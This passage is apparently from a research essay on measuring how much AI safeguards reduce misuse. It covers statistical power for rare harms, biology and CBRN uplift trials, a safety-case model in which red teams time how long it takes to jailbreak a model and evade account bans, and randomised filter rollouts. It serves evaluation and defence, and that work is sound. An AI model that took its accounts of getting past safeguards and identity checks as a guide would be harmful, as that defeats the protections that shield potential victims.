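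Prices could serve as another outcome. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of AI-made nude pictures might indicate how well guardrails are working, since sellers can charge more when the free tools refuse. If so, the price should have dropped while Grok was making such pictures for free and recovered after X restricted it. Better image generators also make the pictures cheaper to produce, so only a sudden change around those dates would be convincing. The price of resold chatbot accounts might be used in the same way, although it also depends on the provider's subscription price.

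Even a well-run study of this kind would measure discussion of crime rather than crime itself. It would miss the hacktivist and the Russian operator unless they posted, along with anyone who has moved to private groups on Telegram or Discord. Some members have also started using chatbots to write filler that makes them look knowledgeable, so not every post reflects its author's own experience.

Forum posts also could not separate the effect of safety training from that of other safeguards, because users rarely know which one stopped them, though the provider does. If Anthropic or OpenAI published monthly counts of malicious hacking requests that the model refused, that a filter blocked and that got through, researchers could compare each series with the complaints on the forums. They would still have to correct the counts for changes in the share of malicious requests the provider detects.

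## Misuse too rare to count

Fraud and hacking produce hundreds of cases a month, but terrorism produces very few, and nobody has yet recorded a mass-casualty attack with a weapon that AI helped to build. Even a well-designed comparison can't detect the effect of safeguards on harms with too few cases to compare.

### How many cases a study needs

Suppose two products have the same number of would-be misusers over the same period, but one has better safeguards. Let A be the expected number of misuse cases for the product with weaker safeguards, and let RR be the misuse rate of the product with better safeguards divided by that of the other. The expected number of cases for the product with better safeguards is then RR × A. If its safeguards reduce misuse by 30 percent relative to the other product, RR is 0.7.

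Events that happen independently and at a steady rate follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The logarithm of such a count has a variance of about 1 divided by the mean, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts has a variance of about

1/A + 1/(RR × A) = (1 + 1/RR) / A.

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of getting a result that is significant at the 5 percent level. For that, ln RR must lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the square root of the variance. Solving for A gives

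A = ((1.96 + 0.84) / ln RR)² × (1 + 1/RR).

| Reduction in misuse | Cases needed, less safeguarded product | Cases expected, better safeguarded product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,491 | 1,342 |
| 30% | 150 | 105 |
| 50% | 49 | 25 |
| 70% | 23 | 7 |

These are recorded cases. If providers detect only 40 percent of misuse, the less safeguarded product must have about 375 actual cases for 150 to be recorded.

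The formula also assumes that cases are independent, which they often aren't. As *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta‐analysis* explains, one event may change the rate of later events in the same person. Counts then vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, and a study needs more cases. *Temperature-controlled Laminar Airflow (TLA) in symptomatic severe asthma* describes a trial that was calculated to need 222 patients. The calculation didn't allow for some patients having many more attacks than others. The variance was more than twice what the planners had assumed, so they would have needed over 444 patients.

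Misuse can be much more clustered than asthma attacks. If each person commits K cases, the number of cases a study needs rises by a factor of roughly

average of K² / average of K.

In the February and March data on Grok, nine people averaged 34 confirmed cases each, another 161 averaged about 3.4, and 669 had one each. This clustering multiplies the number of cases needed by at least 8, so detecting a 30 percent reduction would take a drop from around 1,300 cases to 900, instead of from 150 to 105. Terrorism cases could also be clustered, for instance if one attacker publishes a working jailbreak and others copy it.

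The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* cites a tracker with just over 30 cases spread over at least 11 tools, or about three per tool. If two equally exposed tools had three cases between them, there would be a one in eight chance that all three involved the less safeguarded tool, even if safeguards had no effect. Pooling the tools into a strict and a loose group would help, but 30 cases are enough to detect only a reduction of about 70 percent or more. This assumes that the cases are independent and that both groups have equal numbers of would-be attackers.

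### What zero cases can show

A provider that finds no cases at all has still learned something. If the expected number of cases is m, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), which is 5 percent when m is 3. Zero cases therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any expected number above about three. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and usually write it as an upper limit on the rate:

upper limit = 3 / n,

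where n is the number of people or conversations observed.

Suppose reviewers read 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and find none in which the model helped with weapons. The true rate is then probably below 3 in 100,000. But if the product handles a billion conversations a month, up to 30,000 of them could still contain such help.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a finding of no harm. If reviewers recognise only 40 percent of the misuse cases they read, the upper limit on the misuse rate rises from 3 to 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 per 100,000.

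Finding no cases of misuse in one product is more informative when a comparable product has several. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* makes this point about drug trials, where a moderate number of adverse events in one group and none in the other can be clear evidence of protection. If a loose product had ten cases and an equally exposed strict one had none, the strict product's rate would be at most about 35 percent of the loose one's, with 95 percent confidence.

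For the worst harms, the counts for strict and loose products are both zero. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* made nine predictions about an attack that it treats as credible but yet to happen. If there has been none in the four years since ChatGPT's release, the rule of three still allows an average of up to three attacks every four years. The rule also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful when the models keep improving. And with no attacks involving either kind of product, comparing them provides no information about the ratio of their attack rates.

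### Trials that measure uplift

When crimes are too rare to count, researchers can give volunteers a harmless task that requires similar skills and measure how much AI helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got no scientific instruction and had to work out for themselves which supplies they needed. The assessors didn't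 know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the effect of AI might have been anything from reducing the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

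Low success rates caused much of this uncertainty. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the fact, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are now well over a year old, so current ones could help considerably more.

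AI seems to help novices much more on a computer than at a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with or without AI. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and over 17 percent with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that tests of knowledge can overstate how much AI helps people carry out physical work.

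### With and without safeguards

Neither trial measures what safeguards achieve. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers. The models presumably still had their safety training, but it would rarely have made them refuse help with harmless cells and viruses. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6 percent of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. The researchers conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, but they had no group with the safeguards off, so they can't know how much better those participants would have done without them. Some participants may also have met few refusals because their questions looked like ordinary biology.

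*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word covers several distinct research questions. For safeguards, it helps to imagine a trial with three groups:

| Group | Share who complete the task |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% |
| AI with safeguards | 15% |
| AI without safeguards | 25% |

The unprotected AI gives an uplift of 15 percentage points and the safeguarded AI gives 5, so the safeguards reduce the success rate by 10 points. A trial with only two of the three groups can measure only one of these differences.

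A trial that compares AI with the internet can still set an upper limit on the effect of safeguards. If an unprotected model gives no uplift on a task, safeguards have almost nothing to prevent there. In the laboratory trial, the upper end of the interval corresponds to a success rate of about 17 percent with AI, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group. If the internet group's rate is accurate, removing all of that uplift would have reduced success by at most about 11 percentage points.

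Giving volunteers harmless tasks also avoids the main objection to a trial of safeguards, which is that someone would have to give an unprotected model to a would-be offender. Harmless tasks don't trigger safeguards, but a developer could train a model to treat a harmless subject as forbidden. For example, it could train one copy to refuse questions about a particular harmless virus, leave another copy unchanged, and give each copy to half of the volunteers. If both copies ran without filters, the difference between the two groups' results would isolate the effect of safety training. Letting volunteers turn to other models after a refusal would bring the result closer to a net effect.

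To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 25 to 15 percent, the trial would need about 250 people per group, over three times as many as in the laboratory trial. It would also measure only what people can do, not how many would try.

An Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing safeguards. The researchers asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only public tools, and others began without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts who didn't know who had used the model graded the plans.

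The model met the study's criteria for material uplift only in the radiological domain. Amazon then added adversarial examples to the model's training and updated its content filter, and a second round of testing no longer found uplift above the thresholds. This suggests that the changes helped, but it doesn't show how much, because a score can cross a threshold with little real change. Amazon also changed the training and the filter together, so their effects can't be separated. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are predictions about what would have worked.

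### From hours of effort to expected harm

A developer estimating the risk from rare attacks has to combine such evidence with assumptions about how many people would attack and how hard they would try. Clymer and colleagues show how a hypothetical developer could do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. The misusers in their example are novices who each have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

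The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps of an attack. It then pays a red team to break the model's safeguards and get it to answer these requests. After each hour of work, the developer records how many requests each member has gotten the model to answer so far. An answer counts in full only if it is as useful as one from the model without safeguards.

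Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. A red-teamer who does something that would have led to a ban keeps the account, but the developer adds the hours needed to replace it to their total. A second red team measures those hours by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. The developer then combines the results into a curve, E(r), which gives the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.

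The uplift model turns this extra time into harm. For each situation, the expected annual damage is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that someone succeeds after investing time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The safeguards affect only p(t). If a novice makes Q requests a day, then

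p(with safeguards) at time r/Q + E(r) = p(without safeguards) at time r/Q.

In other words, novices reach the same chance of success, but later, and some give up before then.

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each successful attack kills 100 people, and anyone who finishes the preparations has a 10 percent chance of success. The preparations take 60 days with an assistant that has no safeguards, and evading safeguards adds 90 days.

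| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 40% | 80 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 150 | 5% | 10 |

The safeguards prevent 70 expected deaths a year, while releasing the safeguarded assistant adds 6 compared with not releasing it. The developer releases the assistant only if the 6 is below its limit.

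It also keeps the red team working after release, because outsiders may discover new jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards took three months to push the risk over the limit, because attacks take time to prepare. A month would be far too long for harms that need only a few answers from the model.

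### Which inputs are judgement

Red-teaming supplies only one of the model's main inputs.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team tests, plus extrapolation and some expert adjustment |
| Requests per day, and chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Expert judgement informed by tests of the model's abilities |
| Chance of success without an assistant | Expert judgement |
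| Time that people are willing to invest | Expert judgement |
| Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage per successful attack | Expert judgement |

Small changes in these judgements can matter more than the red team's results, and nobody has good data on how long would-be mass murderers would persist. If 10 percent of novices, rather than 5 percent, would persist for 150 days, expected deaths with the safeguarded assistant double to 20, and the increase from releasing it rises from 6 to 16.

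The laboratory trial is a rare check on this kind of judgement. Before the results were known, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. The error for the internet group could be chance, but the error for the AI group is too large for that. Trials like this could replace some of the guesses about success with and without AI, but not those about attempts or persistence.

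Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They suggest choosing cautious values, so that the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. This is sensible for deciding whether to release a model, but it makes the result a poor estimate of how much harm safeguards prevent. For example, a developer that assumes too many attempts overstates both the remaining risk and the benefit of the safeguards.

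The estimate also rests on the assumption that novices keep making the same requests to the same assistant. If some would switch to a stripped model instead, the figure of 70 deaths in the example overstates the net effect. The red team attacks the training and the filters together, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. The developer could repeat the test with the filters off to measure how many hours the training adds by itself.

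### Randomising the rollout

For common misuse, developers could replace many of these assumptions with experiments on their own products. A company introducing a new filter over several weeks could choose at random which accounts get it first. The accounts still waiting would be a comparison group with the same model, price and publicity, and their users would have, on average, the same intentions.

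A company could test safety training by running an A/B test, like the one OpenAI used to measure sycophancy, on two versions of a model that differ only in that training. Graders shouldn't know which version produced an answer, and the company should look for misuse in the same way in both groups.

Large products have enough traffic to measure changes in rare misuse. If one conversation in 10,000 contains harmful help, 1.5 million conversations per group would include the 150 cases needed to detect a 30 percent reduction. If only 40 percent of cases are detected, each group would need 3.75 million conversations. If the cases were as clustered as those on Grok, each group would need over 30 million, which a product with hundreds of millions of users could still reach quickly.

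Someone with several accounts could spoil the experiment by switching from a protected account to an unprotected one, just as users who are refused spoil a comparison by moving to a rival chatbot. The company could assign all accounts that share a payment method or device to the same group, or randomise whole countries. Randomising countries would prevent more of this switching but leave far fewer independent units to compare.

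The ethical objection is that the company would knowingly leave some accounts less protected without the potential victims' consent. But gradual rollouts already do this. If a filter will take four weeks to reach everyone, choosing the order at random doesn't lengthen the average wait, and it lets the company learn whether the filter works.

This reply is convincing only if the company had other reasons to go slowly, such as checking that the filter doesn't block legitimate work. If it could safely protect everyone today, delaying for an experiment would put people at risk. If a flaw might help someone build a weapon, the company should fix it at once, and the experiment would have too few cases to be useful anyway. For spam or small-scale fraud, a short delay is easier to defend, especially if the company decides in advance how much harm would make it end the experiment.

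Some experiments avoid the objection almost entirely. When a company plans to loosen a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in August 2026, it can keep the stricter version for a random share of accounts, leaving them better protected than under the original plan. If investigators have more suspicious accounts than they can review, they can choose at random among those that look equally dangerous. Comparing the accounts they review first with those still waiting would show how much misuse a quick ban prevents.

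These experiments can't measure the rate of attacks that almost never happen, but they could improve the models used to estimate it. A company could measure how long people keep trying after a refusal, and how much stronger safeguards change that. Experts would still have to judge whether someone planning a mass killing gives up as easily as someone planning a fraud.
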